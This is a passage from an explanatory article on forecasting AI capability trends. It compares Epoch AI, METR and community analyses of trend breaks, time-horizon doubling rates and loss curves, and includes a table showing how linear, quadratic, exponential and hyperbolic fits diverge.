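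Epoch AI then examined the change more carefully in its April 2026 report. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures, using only models released up to a certain date, and checked the predictions for the following six months. It repeated the test, moving the date forward one model at a time.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the most accurate forecasts of the general index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a mathematics index. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several steadily accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

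A single straight line predicted best for WeirdML, the measure without a jump. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results from the same family of tests into human working time and also finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. It uses a language model's estimates of how long people would take, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but multiplying all the horizons by the same factor moves a line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. An error that grows with task difficulty would change the slope. METR may have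 introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

The date of a break can also depend on which company leads. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, separates the general index by laboratory. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when they had a break of about the same size. The frontier trend, which records only the best model from any company, followed OpenAI after the first break and Anthropic after the second.

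If the second break happened because AI assistance accelerated the whole field, on top of the speedup from the reasoning models of 2024, progress should now be about four times as fast as before 2024. But nostalgebraist sees the pace double only once at each company, and suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. That is a reasonable alternative to METR's explanation, though the public data are sparse and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

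Even the shape of Anthropic's break is uncertain. METR had argued against explaining it as only a single jump caused by Anthropic's larger Mythos models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's internal index without the trend lines and then with different ones, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. A forecaster who fits one steeper line through the same points will treat part of the jump as a permanent increase in the rate of progress.

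By late 2026, OpenAI's loss was falling much faster than before. According to Techkoll, a METR research note of 5 December 2026 points out that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index changed pace when the loss did. The note proposes that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. Improvement in that skill can raise test scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes.

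On this hypothesis, better use of output tokens drove OpenAI's scores during the flat years, and pretraining contributed more in 2026. This accounts for the large gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3. But for the index to keep a steady pace through 2026, gains from better token use must have slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up, and the hypothesis allows for that timing but doesn't explain it. METR presents the hypothesis only as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports.

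### What each curve predicts

The choice of curve for a time trend can matter more than whether the trend had a break. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years, then speeds up by 90% to 15.2 points a year for two more. The table shows the gain since the start for this two-line trend and four alternatives. The single line is the best fit to the values at the start, year 2 and year 4, and the other curves pass through all three values.

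| Curve | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 21 | 44 | 67 | 90 |
| Two straight lines | 16 | 46 | 77 | 107 |
| Quadratic | 16 | 46 | 91 | 150 |
| Exponential | 16 | 46 | 104 | 214 |
| Hyperbolic | 16 | 46 | 127 | 928 |

During the first four years, the last four curves stay within 3 points of one another. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, so a difference of 3 points is hard to see in real scores. By year 8, the forecasts range from 107 to 928. The hyperbola reaches infinity about five months later. No real measure of progress can do that, but it shows how little the first four years restrict the curve. The acceleration has already finished if the curve is two straight lines, but it continues if the curve is quadratic, exponential or hyperbolic.

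A small change in the slope of an exponential also has large effects. In 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months and report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the faster rate continues for two years, a 27-hour horizon will grow to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At the older rate, it would grow to about 290 hours, less than two months of full-time work.

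Loss can't fall linearly with time for long. A loss of 0.80 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero in about five years, and a model would then have to predict every token of the test code with certainty. A power law with a floor never reaches zero, and it implies that the fall will slow unless compute grows faster or the training recipe improves faster. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, but fits to past runs can't show whether that will happen.

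A forecast based on release dates also assumes that the causes of past progress will continue together. If chip supplies tightened and compute only doubled each year, a line fitted to release dates would still predict the same progress, while a line fitted to compute would predict less. Forecasting under those conditions requires separate estimates of the growth of compute, the gain from compute with a fixed recipe, and the rate at which recipes improve. The plot of released models combines all three in one slope, but a ladder can provide the second.
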